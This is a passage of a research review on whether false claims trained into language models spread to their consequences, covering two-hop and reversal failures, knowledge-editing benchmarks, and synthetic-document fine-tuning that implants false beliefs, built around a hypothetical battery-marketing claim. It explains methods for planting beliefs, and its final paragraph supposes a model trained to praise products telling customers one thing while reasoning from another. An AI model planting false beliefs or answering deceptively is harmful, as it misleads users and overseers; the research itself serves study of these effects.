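The network seems to have answered these questions by associating the subject directly with the final answer, rather than by reasoning in two steps. Lin and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer model forms this direct association when given the identity examples, and they found a similar pattern in their small transformers. They also fine-tuned pretrained language models on single facts. When this training led to a correct two-hop answer, the model had also become more likely to produce that answer from a prompt that included the subject but left out the relation leading to the bridge entity.

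In a belief-propagation test, the model might answer 11 through a direct association between the Calder battery and 11. That answer would still be evidence that the promotional claim had spread, provided that no training text had mentioned the number alongside the product, because the association could then only have formed by way of sodium.

Lin and colleagues suggest that large models already acquire a form of identity bridge in pretraining, because they learn to repeat words. If so, this bridge does not guarantee that a model can combine two facts. Llama 3 8B can presumably repeat the name "Hay", but it still could not give the birthplace of Russ's spouse.

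### When the bridge still resembles the old entity

The experiment closest to the Calder case replaced facts about real things in ordinary language models. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), a single-author preprint, used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and checked the main result on one with 14 billion. In each run, Shi fine-tuned a model on one false claim, such as that gelato was created in Portugal, and six paraphrases of it. Shi then asked the model for something that follows from the claim and a familiar fact, such as the capital of the country where gelato originated.

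The models could state the new claims 97 to 100% of the time, and before the training they knew 86 to 91% of the second facts. But they answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 51 to 54% of questions built on the same chains with their original facts.

| Model | Original facts | New fact, ordinary fine-tuning | New fact, Shi's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 71% |
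| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 38% | 78% |

The scores depend on how answers are marked. Shi counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in a short reply to either of two wordings of the question. A stricter rule, which rejected replies that also named the bridge entity or the old answer, reduced Qwen2.5-7B's scores to 35% with its original facts and 15% after fine-tuning, but the gap between the two remained.

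Shi then examined the hidden state at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge, such as "the country where gelato originated", and compared it with the original model's hidden states when it read the name of the new or the old entity in a neutral sentence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the second lookup draws on the bridge until about layer 24 of 28. At that layer, the hidden state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before fine-tuning, and in only 38% afterwards. After fine-tuning, then, the model could say "Portugal" when asked directly, but in most cases the hidden state that should have represented Portugal was still closer to Italy.

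Substituting the right representation fixed many of the failures. Shi replaced only the hidden state at the bridge, using the one the original model produced when it processed the new entity's name. Accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B rose from between 21 and 28%, depending on the training method, to 54 or 55%, and it reached 35 to 45% in Llama 3 and 45 to 51% in Qwen3. Inserting the hidden state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so the improvement did not come simply from altering the hidden state. The later layers could evidently look up the second fact when they had the right entity.

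Shi concludes that the model's reasoning is intact and that fine-tuning stores the fact in the wrong form. Shi tested a training method that adds practice questions requiring reasoning from the new claim, but it did no better on these questions than ordinary fine-tuning. Shi's own method instead trains the hidden state at the bridge phrase to be closer to the state the model has when it reads the new entity's name. Models trained this way combined the new facts more often than they had combined their original ones.

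The substitution experiment locates the failure at the bridge, but it does not settle whether the model had accepted the claim about gelato. The researcher supplied the representation of Portugal, and a model that rejected the claim would still know Portugal's capital.

In another experiment, Shi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on true facts that it could already state, then asked it two-hop questions that depended on them. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 75% to 57%, while Shi's method raised it to 89%. Some of the drop probably came from general damage, since accuracy on unrelated facts also fell, from 75% to 69%. But the model already accepted the facts it was trained on, so disbelief is not a plausible explanation. Training on a claim can evidently make a model worse at reasoning from it even when the model accepts the claim.

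### Where the accounts conflict

Biran and colleagues and Shi agree that timing matters. In Shi's tests, inserting the correct bridge entity in the early to middle layers helped the model find the second fact, but inserting it in the late layers did not. Biran and colleagues suspect that the later layers lack the second fact, whereas Shi's substitution experiment indicates that those layers can often find it when the bridge entity is correct. Zhang and colleagues' network lacked a usable second fact in its upper layers, but only for facts that had never appeared in combination during its training. So the cause may depend on the question, with the model more likely to get the bridge entity wrong when the second fact is familiar, and more likely to lack that fact in its later layers when it is rare.

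Shi also got the opposite result from Balesni and colleagues when training the network to represent the bridge entity. Shi argues that Balesni and colleagues aimed at the wrong representation. When Shi used Balesni and colleagues' two targets on the half-real questions, accuracy stayed between 9 and 22%, while Shi's own target raised it from 17% to 49% in Llama 3 8B. However, the original experiments also differed in that Balesni and colleagues trained the bridge for some people and tested it on others, while Shi trained it for the same facts that the test used.

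Shi's repair does not carry over to other facts. After it rewrote 120 facts of one type, accuracy on other facts of that type was 56%, compared with 54% before. Shi also did not test chains in which every entity was invented. The method needs an entity that the model can already represent when it reads the name, such as sodium but not a fictional person called Hay. This might partly explain why half-real questions are easier than wholly invented ones.

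The results also conflict on whether a new claim is harder to use as the first or the second fact in a chain of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' network failed when a fact it had seen only on its own came second. Shi's fine-tuned models answered 81 to 89% of questions correctly when the new claim came second, but the right answer to those questions is the same word the models were trained to say. Suppose a model is trained on promotional texts saying that the Calder battery uses sodium, and it has long known that a certain scooter runs on that battery. If asked which element the scooter's battery uses, the model might reply "sodium" because it has combined the two facts, or because the question resembles the promotional texts closely enough to prompt the word.

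### Whether the limit is architectural

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it has to produce output. A long enough chain of facts would exceed this limit in any transformer that doesn't write out its reasoning. Balesni and colleagues cite proofs that transformers without a chain of thought cannot solve certain kinds of problem, but add that it is unclear how much these proofs matter for models with more than a hundred layers.

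Two hops are well within that limit. Standard networks learned to combine two facts when their training included combined questions, identity examples or Shi's extra target. Zhang and colleagues' loop did change the design, but it worked by reusing layers rather than adding more. Calling the two-hop curse an "architectural limit" is therefore misleading. The architecture makes the failure likely because what one layer learns is not automatically available to another, and ordinary training often doesn't correct this.

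An architectural limit might affect every claim in much the same way, so a researcher could measure it once per model and allow for it, but a failure that depends on training can differ from claim to claim. Shi also tested AlphaEdit, a knowledge-editing method that alters weights in the early layers. Models edited with AlphaEdit scored 46 to 53% on the same two-hop questions for which fine-tuned models scored about 30%, but only 2 to 12% when the edited fact came second.

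### What this means for the Calder test

In Shi's tests, models that could state a new claim sometimes gave the old answer to a question about its consequences. After fine-tuning on the claim that gelato came from Portugal, Qwen2.5-7B gave Rome as the capital of the country where gelato originated. A researcher who saw only that answer could easily conclude that the model had never accepted the claim.

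The other common error in Shi's tests was naming the bridge entity, which made up 25 to 56% of the wrong answers. For instance, after learning that the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya was a citizen of Latvia, the model gave "Latvia" as the official language of her country. Such a reply is weaker evidence than it seems that the model completed the first hop. In one of Shi's examples, two models answered with the new entity's name even though the hidden state at the bridge was still closer to the old entity. So if the model replies "sodium" when asked for the atomic number, the question may only have prompted it to repeat a word from the promotional texts.

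Shi's results also expose a weakness in the matched control claim about the Marlow battery. The Calder claim has to replace lithium as the bridge, so a model may answer wrongly because it still reasons from lithium. The Marlow battery is a new product with no older element to replace, so wrong answers about it cannot have this cause. The control could therefore miss the error that most resembles disbelief.

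## Do reversal failures mislead these tests in the same way?

The questions so far have named the Calder battery and asked about sodium or its properties. A researcher could also ask the reverse, "Which company's battery uses sodium?" Because of the reversal curse, a model trained on "The Calder battery uses sodium" may fail to mention the Calder battery, whether or not it believes the claim.

The reversal curse involves only one fact, so unlike the two-hop curse, it affects questions that don't require combining facts. Its severity depends heavily on how the model learned the fact. After ordinary fine-tuning on a fact stated in only one order, models almost never reverse it, but recent models can reverse most well-known facts.

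### Facts that work in only one order

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the problem and measured it by fine-tuning GPT-3 on short sentences about invented celebrities. In 30 of the facts the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another 30 the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The training text gave each of these facts in 30 wordings that kept its original order. It also contained other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed.

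The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, could answer new questions only in the order it had seen:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. But strict marking does not explain the zeros, because when the prompt gave a description, the model assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training text. Larger models, more facts and different training settings made no difference.

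Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It could name the parent 79% of the time, which gave the researchers 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent from each pair and asked for a child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The researchers call this evidence tentative because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. Llama 1 models without such training had the same difficulty.

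When the statement was in the prompt, GPT-3 models of all sizes reversed 97 to 100% of the invented facts, so they could evidently infer "B is A" from "A is B". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from controlled experiments, in which training on both orders made accuracy nearly identical in the two directions.

### Why training leaves the reverse direction untouched

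Language models learn by predicting the next token. When a model in training reads "The Calder battery uses", its weights are adjusted to make "sodium" more probable. The model never has to predict "Calder" from "sodium" here, so the sentence doesn't train it to give that answer. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the adjustment may add information about sodium to the model's representation of the Calder battery without adding information about the battery to its representation of sodium.

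Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, worked this out mathematically for a transformer with one layer. In their simplified model, everything the network knows is in a table of scores, Y. Each row stands for an entity in the prompt and each column for a possible next token. The probability that the model answers b when the prompt contains a is

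P(b | a) = exp(Y[a, b]) ÷ Σₓ exp(Y[a, x])

where the sum covers every token x in the vocabulary. All the scores start at zero, so every answer is equally likely.

Training on the Calder sentence raises Y[Calder, sodium]. A question that starts from sodium depends instead on the row for sodium, particularly Y[sodium, Calder], which the training has not raised. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the probability of the trained answer approaches 1, while the probability of the reverse answer never exceeds 1/M, the probability of guessing it at random from the M tokens in the vocabulary.

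The same argument explains the two-hop failure. Suppose the model also trains on "sodium has atomic number 11", which raises Y[sodium, 11]. Answering a question that goes straight from the Calder battery to the atomic number depends on Y[Calder, 11], which neither sentence has raised. Zhu and colleagues call the property behind the reversal failure asymmetry and the one behind the two-hop failure intransitivity. In both cases, training strengthens only the links stated in the text, not the links that follow from them.

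The proof is more convincing for reversal than for two-hop questions, because a one-layer network has no later layer in which to look up a second fact. For reversal, Zhu and colleagues also trained a 24-layer network on 140 pairs of entities in both orders and 60 pairs in one order only. It learned the trained order of those 60 pairs almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the reverse order, for which the scores stayed close to zero.

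### Remedies in training

Newer models still fail to reverse facts after ordinary fine-tuning. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and found that it reversed close to 0% of the test facts.

They also tried training the model to reproduce a full sentence from a version with some words hidden. This raised reversal accuracy to 45% on facts about invented celebrities, but only to about 17% on comparisons between things with nonsense names. When the researchers never hid the first entity in the sentence, accuracy fell back to 0%. So in the Calder case, the training would have to make the model predict "Calder" from the rest of the sentence.

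Even the successful models seemed to store a fact and its reverse separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the networks' internal states for each fact and its reverse, and the two were about as different as states for separate facts. Their tests could detect only linear relationships, so a more complicated one might exist.

Other remedies change the training text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each passage twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They argue that more ordinary text would not solve the problem, because most facts appear too rarely to occur in both orders.

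In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) adapted the identity examples that Lin and colleagues used for two-hop questions. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented marriages. After ordinary training, it answered none of the reverse questions correctly. Accuracy rose to about 50% when they added sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which mention the reverse relation without stating that Bob's wife is Alice. Simpler sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. Accuracy fell to about 10% when names were three tokens long, so the method might not help much with long product names.

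Some language models fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that these models still have some reversal failures.

A researcher testing a commercial model usually can't tell whether its developer used any of these methods. The training text may also supply the reverse direction by accident. For example, if one of the promotional brochures lists the Calder battery under a heading such as "Sodium batteries", the training text contains both orders. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that models reversed some facts at above-chance rates when the facts belonged to a larger, coherent body of knowledge, possibly because other statements supported the reversed conclusion.

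### Which consequences run backwards

A belief-propagation test avoids restating the claim, and an easy way to do that is to leave out its subject. The question then has to start from the attribute, so the effort to avoid prompting the model can turn a forward question into a reverse one. The following questions all test the claim that the Calder battery uses sodium:

| Question | What the model has to do |
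|---|---|
| What is the atomic number of the element in the Calder battery? | Use the claim forwards, then a chemistry fact forwards |
| Which of the company's batteries uses sodium? | Use the claim backwards |
| Which of the company's batteries contain no lithium? | Find every product with a given property |
| Who designed the company's sodium battery? | Use the claim backwards, then another fact about the battery forwards |
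| Which of the company's batteries uses the element with atomic number 11? | Use a chemistry fact backwards, then the claim backwards |

The same difficulty can be hard to notice in practical tasks. If a customer asks for a battery without lithium, the model has to recall a product from a property. It may leave out the Calder battery because it fails to make that link, even if it would correctly describe the battery when asked about it by name.

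The reverse question must also have a definite answer. Several real companies make sodium batteries, so a model that answers "Which company's battery uses sodium?" by naming one of them has not made a mistake. Asking about "the company's batteries" narrows the choice. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping A and B does not always give a valid reverse question.

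The last question in the table requires both a reversal and a combination. The model must go from 11 to sodium, which should be easy because it has probably read that fact in both orders, and then from sodium to the Calder battery, which the promotional texts may never have trained. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model combines two facts 60% of the time when it can recall both, that writing out the steps removes this difficulty, and that the chances of success at each stage are independent:

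| | From the battery to the number | From the number to the battery |
|---|---|---|
| First fact recalled | 99% | 98% |
| Second fact recalled | 98% | 10% |
| Expected success without written steps | 58% | 6% |
| Expected success with written steps | 97% | 10% |

In this example the model accepts the claim equally in both columns. A researcher who used the forward question as the compositional baseline for the reverse one would expect 58%, observe 6%, and wrongly conclude that the model did not believe the claim. The question about the Marlow battery therefore has to run in the same direction as the question about the Calder battery.

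Chains with reversals can be difficult even when the prompt supplies the facts. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes a model that had to follow several links through a table in its prompt. It learned to do this almost perfectly when it could read each line from left to right, but made little progress when it had to find an item on the right and report the one on the left. GPT-3's success in Berglund and colleagues' experiment required only one reversal.

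### The answers that reversal failures produce

A two-hop failure may produce the old answer, but in a reversal failure the model will often name some other battery or say it doesn't know. Neither reply is specifically what we would expect from a model relying on lithium, so a careful researcher would treat both as uninformative.

A model can also give old answers to reverse questions if earlier texts linked lithium to the Calder battery in that order. Training on the promotional texts might then change what the model says about the battery but leave the older reverse link intact. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* describes this problem in knowledge editing, where an edit can change the forward fact without changing what the model retrieves in reverse. The model might answer "the Calder battery" when asked which of the company's batteries uses lithium, then "sodium" when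 asked what the Calder battery uses. These answers contradict each other, but each could come from a separate link, so the contradiction alone would not establish that the model had rejected the promotional claim.

### Whether written-out reasoning helps

A chain of thought helps less with a reverse question than with a two-hop one, because the model would first need to write "Calder", the word it cannot recall from sodium.

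A model can sometimes get round a reversal failure by listing the company's products and recalling the element in each, so that every lookup runs forwards. *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) supports this idea with facts about parents and children. Scoring candidate answers from child to parent, the direction a model already knew, identified the right ones more accurately than relying on its reverse answers. The method works only if the Calder battery is among the candidates. A model can probably list one company's products more easily than every battery in the world, so a chain of thought should also help more with the narrower question.

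Reasoning helps a good deal with well-known facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They called a question direct if its answer came later in the article than the thing it asked about, and reverse if it came earlier. They counted only facts that a model could reproduce when given the original passage leading up to them. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts from direct questions and 74% from reverse ones. Reasoning added about 12 percentage points to the first figure and 19 to the second, reducing the gap from 9 points to 2.

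These results do not carry over to a claim learned in fine-tuning. Other pages probably state many of the Wikipedia facts in the opposite order, so GPT-5 may already have had a weak reverse association that reasoning helped it use. A model that learned about the Calder battery only from promotional texts may have no such association.

Calderon and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice versions of the questions. Reverse questions in this format were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The researchers conclude that the models know the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse. Another possible explanation is that the choices supply the missing subjects. A model that sees "Calder" and "Marlow" among the options can recall which element each battery contains and pick the one that matches, without any link from sodium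 to Calder.

Multiple choice makes a reverse question a fairer test of the promotional claim. If the model can name the element in each battery but still picks the Marlow battery as the one that uses sodium, difficulty recalling the name "Calder" cannot be the reason.

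## Do false claims trained into a model spread to their consequences?

False claims trained into a language model often spread to their consequences, but how far they spread depends heavily on the training. When researchers change a single fact, the model often states the new fact but still fails questions that depend on it. When they train the model on thousands of varied documents that treat the claim as true, the claim also appears in the model's code, advice and estimates, even when nobody asks about it. Some of this wider spread may come from memory rather than reasoning, because the documents can also state the claim's consequences.

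Implanted claims are the best-studied stand-in for biased claims, such as the Calder claim, that a model holds in its weights. Researchers choose the claim and the training text, and they know how the model answered before training. They can rarely do this with a bias found in a finished commercial model.

### Editing single facts

Much of the early evidence comes from knowledge editing, which changes a single fact in a trained model by altering its weights. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, pointed out that changing one fact implies changes to others, which they call ripple effects. They built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test for them. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) lists its six groups of tests, which for the Calder claim would look roughly like this:

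| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | A list of the company's sodium batteries should now include the Calder battery |
| Compositionality I | The atomic number of the element in the Calder battery should now be 11 |
| Compositionality II | A scooter that runs on the Calder battery should now have a sodium battery |
| Subject aliasing | The model should also answer "sodium" when the question uses the battery's product code |
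| Preservation | The battery's other ingredients should stay the same |
| Relation specificity | The battery's designer and price should stay the same |

The last two groups check that the edit has not spread too far.

Cohen and colleagues found that prominent editing methods often failed to change related facts consistently. Simply putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best. Later papers differ on which tests are hardest. According to *RIPPLECOT*, models do worst on the two compositionality groups, which use two-hop questions, while *ChainEdit* (2025) describes logical generalisation as the most challenging.

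*MQuAKE* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses longer questions, with two to four hops. One part of the benchmark uses invented changes to facts, and a widely used version of that part has 1,000 cases for each number of hops. The other part has 1,868 cases based on real changes, such as a country's new head of state. Each case has three wordings of the same question (*Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis*, 2025).

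Zhong and colleagues tested several editing methods on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model from 2021. On the real changes, every method except fine-tuning got the model to state the new facts almost perfectly, but its accuracy on multi-hop questions fell well below what it had been before the edits. That accuracy recovered substantially when the model wrote out its steps, so the edited facts were available but the model had trouble using them internally. Accuracy fell further when the researchers made many edits at once.

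### Whether these benchmarks supply a baseline

The comparison with GPT-J before editing is a rough compositional baseline. It uses the same model and the same kind of question, so it rules out the simplest explanation for the edited model's failures, that GPT-J could never answer such questions. But GPT-J's training text may have paired the subject with the old answer many times, whereas no text paired the subject with the new answer. Part of the drop could therefore come from losing that direct association.

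RippleEdits uses a different safeguard, condition queries, which check that the model already knows the other facts a test requires. These queries account for missing knowledge, but they don't measure how often the model would have combined the same facts without the edit. Shi's comparison of newly trained facts with original ones, described earlier, does measure this.

Average scores on these benchmarks can also hide a failure to spread. In the version of MQuAKE that Shi used, 241 of the 300 two-hop test cases for one model ended with the edited fact, so the right answer was the word the model had been trained to say. A method could score well overall even if the model almost never used a new fact as the bridge to another. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) avoids this problem by separating 240 questions in which the edited fact comes first,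 as it does in the question about the Calder battery's atomic number, from 359 in which it comes second. It also measures accuracy separately on the edited fact, the unedited fact and the combined question.

A model can reach a correct final answer through faulty steps. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore adds a stricter measure for models that write out their reasoning, which counts a question as solved only if every intermediate answer is also correct.

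### Training on 40,000 documents

Slocum and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, which has about ten times as many parameters as the models in Shi's experiments, and implanted one false claim at a time. Their 24 claims fell into four classes:

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The United States dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |
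| Events before the training data ends | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each claim, the researchers wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. They then tried three ways of getting the model to accept it:

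- **Prompting.** Another language model wrote 20 prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best in a preliminary test.
- **Knowledge editing.** They broke the description into single-sentence facts and wrote these into the weights with AlphaEdit.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning.** A language model generated 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks. The researchers trained Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

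The generated documents averaged about 500 tokens, so each claim had some 20 million tokens of supporting text. In Shi's ordinary fine-tuning, each claim had only one sentence and six paraphrases.

The three tests of spread were those described earlier for the cake-baking claim: practical tasks, questions about direct consequences, and rough estimates. Prompting and synthetic document fine-tuning both did well. Models usually acted on the implanted claim in practical tasks, except when it was egregious, and applied it when reasoning about things several steps away. For example, the false law of gravity affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Fine-tuning's success on the practical tasks is more impressive because the training documents looked nothing like those tasks.

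The claims also carried over to other languages. The documents were all in English, but the trained models gave the false answers just as often when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

The results for events after the model's training cutoff are harder to interpret. Most of these claims denied or altered surprising real events, so the false versions often sounded more likely than the truth. Llama gave many answers consistent with the false versions even before it was trained on them. A high score on these claims is therefore evidence of spread only to the extent that it exceeds Llama's score before that training.

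Knowledge editing performed poorly, often implanting one part of a claim without the rest, and editing in more versions of each sentence did not consistently help. This seems to conflict with Shi's finding that AlphaEdit beat ordinary fine-tuning on two-hop questions. The likely reason is that Slocum and colleagues tested claims with many parts, while AlphaEdit is designed to link one subject to one object. When the edit used a short sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%", the model could not connect it to the rest of the story, and longer sentences made the edit less precise. Slocum and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence about how well editing would spread a simple claim like "The Calder battery uses sodium".

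### Why varied documents spread a claim further

Synthetic document fine-tuning differs from single-fact training in the amount of text, its variety and the background story around the claim. To isolate variety, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training texts at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every text was a paraphrase of the original description.

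Models trained on paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but they did much worse on tests of whether the claim had spread. The researchers conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the claim with its existing knowledge.

Another possible explanation is that the model recalled the consequences from its training documents instead of working them out. The description included the claim's "potential implications", and the prompts asked for many kinds of document about the same imagined world. A more varied collection is likely to state more of the claim's consequences outright.

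This could happen, for example, with the claim that financial traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. According to the description, high-frequency trading firms already build this tendency into their algorithms, and a hedge fund improved its predictions by 23% by doing so. When given the practical task of improving a high-frequency trading algorithm, the trained model proposed modelling the tendency. That is a sensible consequence of the claim, but it is also something firms already do, according to the description.

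One question about consequences was whether a master's degree in finance should require courses in psychology and neuroscience. The trained model recommended the courses. The description never discusses such a requirement, so the training documents were less likely to contain the answer. But a generator asked for varied documents about trading psychology could easily have produced a syllabus or a university press release that did.

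A clean test would choose some consequences in advance, remove every document that states them, and then ask the model about them. Slocum and colleagues report no such test. They examined many other features of the documents and found that consistency with the description and clear statements of the claim mattered much more than realism. Clearer documents could help a model learn the claim, but they could also state more of its consequences.

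### Long answers and how the judge scored them

The tests also let the model write at length. In its answer about the finance degree, the trained model cited the invented discoverer of the Fibonacci effect, a study of brain scans, an analysis of 14 million trades and the hedge fund's 23% improvement, and recommended the courses on that basis. Once it had written out the claim, it could use its own words as premises, as in a chain of thought. The answer is therefore good evidence that the model recalls the claim when it is relevant, but no evidence that it could combine the claim with another fact before writing anything.

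The researchers used one format that asks for only a letter, but those multiple-choice questions are about the claim itself. So are the questions in their experiments on longer reasoning. None of these questions measure how often a trained model can give a consequence as a bare answer, as the Calder question requires.

A second language model judged the answers, mainly by looking for details specific to the true or false version. This is not always the same as checking whether the claim changed the answer. In one example, the size of a model's estimate had little to do with whether it mentioned the claim. The researchers asked for the yearly tuition revenue of certain graduate programmes in behavioural psychology and finance. The prompted model mentioned the Fibonacci claim as a source of growing interest and estimated $23 million. The edited model didn't use the claim and estimated $23.4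 million. The fine-tuned model estimated $66 million, but that included $12.7 million from research partnerships, which the researchers had not asked about.

The judge also followed different rules in different tests for answers that didn't address the false claim. For questions about direct consequences, it was usually instructed to count an answer that said nothing specific to the claim as agreement with the truth. In the rough estimates, an answer that mentioned neither version counted as ambiguous, and the researchers excluded it. Suppose a model trained on the Calder texts gives general advice about battery storage and never names an element. The first rule would count that as evidence against belief, even if the model accepts the claim and just didn't think of it, while the second would exclude the answer.

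Fine-tuning on many documents about one topic also made models bring it up where it did not belong. For example, a model trained on a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might cite Relyvrio and its invented trial results when asked how regulators assess drugs for rare neurological diseases. Mixing in ordinary web pages and marking the generated documents with a tag reduced this tendency, but the final models still mentioned their topics somewhat more than the original model did. Some of the apparent spread may therefore come from a topic being unusually prominent in the model.

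A matched control would help with several of these problems. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true claims with the same procedure as 20 false ones for an experiment on internal representations, but they report no tests of whether the true claims spread to their consequences. Such tests would have given a rough compositional baseline, and might have shown whether egregious claims spread less because the model rejected them or because their consequences were harder to work out.

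### Related statements in smaller models

Informal experiments tested two smaller Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, without using long answers. The experimenter trained each model on 40,000 to 80,000 synthetic documents for one of three false claims: bad instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the idea that the results of arithmetic depend on location. For each claim there were 20 statements that it would make more likely if true, 20 negations of those statements and 20 unrelated statements. For example, if astronomers had found a new dwarf planet, schools would be more likely to have updated their science curricula in 2025. The experimenter removed statements that only reworded the claim.

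The models did not answer questions about these statements. The experimenter used a probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal activity, to estimate how strongly the model represented each statement as true, on a scale from 0 to 1. These were the average changes after training:

| Claim | Model | The claim | Its consequences | Negated consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
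| Cake baking | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Arithmetic | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

If a claim spreads coherently, its consequences should rise and their negations should fall. The arithmetic claim followed this pattern in both models, but the cake claim did so only in the smaller one. In the larger, 8B model, the cake and planet claims rose while their consequences fell slightly.

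The cake result in the 8B model is not clear evidence of a failure to draw consequences, because the score for the claim itself only rose from 0.09 to 0.47. By this measure, the model still represented the claim as slightly more likely false than true, so there was little reason for its consequences to change. In the same model, the arithmetic claim rose from 0.40 to 0.94, and its consequences moved as expected. The planet claim is uninformative because both models scored it at 0.85 or more before training, which left it little room to rise.

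The spread in the 3B model is less impressive than the table suggests, because its scores for unrelated statements moved too. Training on false claims also narrowed the gap between the average scores for obviously true and obviously false statements. In the 8B model, this gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary dialogue left the gap almost unchanged, but training on mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75, so false claims are not the only possible cause.

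Such blurring could pull extreme scores towards the middle, which would look like spread. Consequences that began with low scores did tend to rise most, and those that began with high scores tended to fall. But unrelated statements showed no such pattern, so blurring is unlikely to explain all of the change. The dialogue and mathematics texts served to detect side effects of training and did not supply a compositional baseline.

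### From implanted claims to biased ones

The Calder claim probably resembles the false events that Slocum and colleagues set before the model's training cutoff. It contradicts something in the training data, but nothing in basic chemistry. Slocum and colleagues found that training instilled claims more successfully when the original model already assigned them a fairly high probability, so a large model could plausibly come to accept that one battery uses sodium.

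Whether the claim then spreads depends on how varied the promotional texts are. If the company published hundreds of near-identical brochures, the training would resemble the paraphrase experiment, in which models answered direct questions well but used the claim less elsewhere. The old answer about the battery's atomic number would then be weak evidence of disbelief. If the texts also included technical manuals, safety guides and recycling instructions, the researcher could expect the claim to spread further, so a missing consequence would be stronger evidence of disbelief.

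There is little sign that training leads a model to discount a claim because it comes from an advertiser. Slocum and colleagues attributed their documents to respected institutions, fictional ones or none at all, and found no clear difference in how well the claims took hold. Even a notice at the top of each document saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false had little effect, except on egregious claims.

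The proportion of true to false texts matters more. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on true and false statements about 52 well-known facts. One false statement put the atomic number of gold at 78 instead of 79. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. That rose to 27 to 33% when half were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were. If the model was trained on many accurate pages about the Calder battery alongside the brochures, it may never have adopted the new claim.

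Churina and colleagues found that false answers carried over to new wordings but, unlike in Slocum and colleagues' experiment, only imperfectly to other languages. Churina and colleagues used much smaller models, and their training texts restated single facts without a background story. Their models also did worse on a general test of common sense, but they did not test the models on consequences of the particular claims. Their results therefore concern whether a claim takes hold, which researchers must establish before asking how far it spreads.

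Implanted and biased claims differ mainly in why the model makes them. In these experiments, the false claim appeared in training as ordinary information about the world, and nothing rewarded the model for making it to please someone or fill a role. A developer who rewards a model for praising the company's products might instead teach it when to say "sodium". The model could then say "sodium" to customers and still use lithium when it calculates a shipping weight.

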